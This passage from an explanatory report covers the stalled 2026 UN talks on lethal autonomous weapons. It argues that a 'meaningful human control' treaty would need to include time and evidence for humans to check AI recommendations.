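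Negotiations under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced less. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Travers expected states to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (*Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026). The 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). States agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

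Many states want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control", and Human Rights Watch (2023) describes proposals to ban autonomous weapons that operate without it. Such a treaty could restrict the automatic modes in which an operator has only seconds to stop a launch. It would do less to prevent cases like the false report on the Chinese ship or the strike on Minab, because people already had the authority to say no in both. To address such cases, states would have to define control to include the time and evidence needed to check a recommendation.
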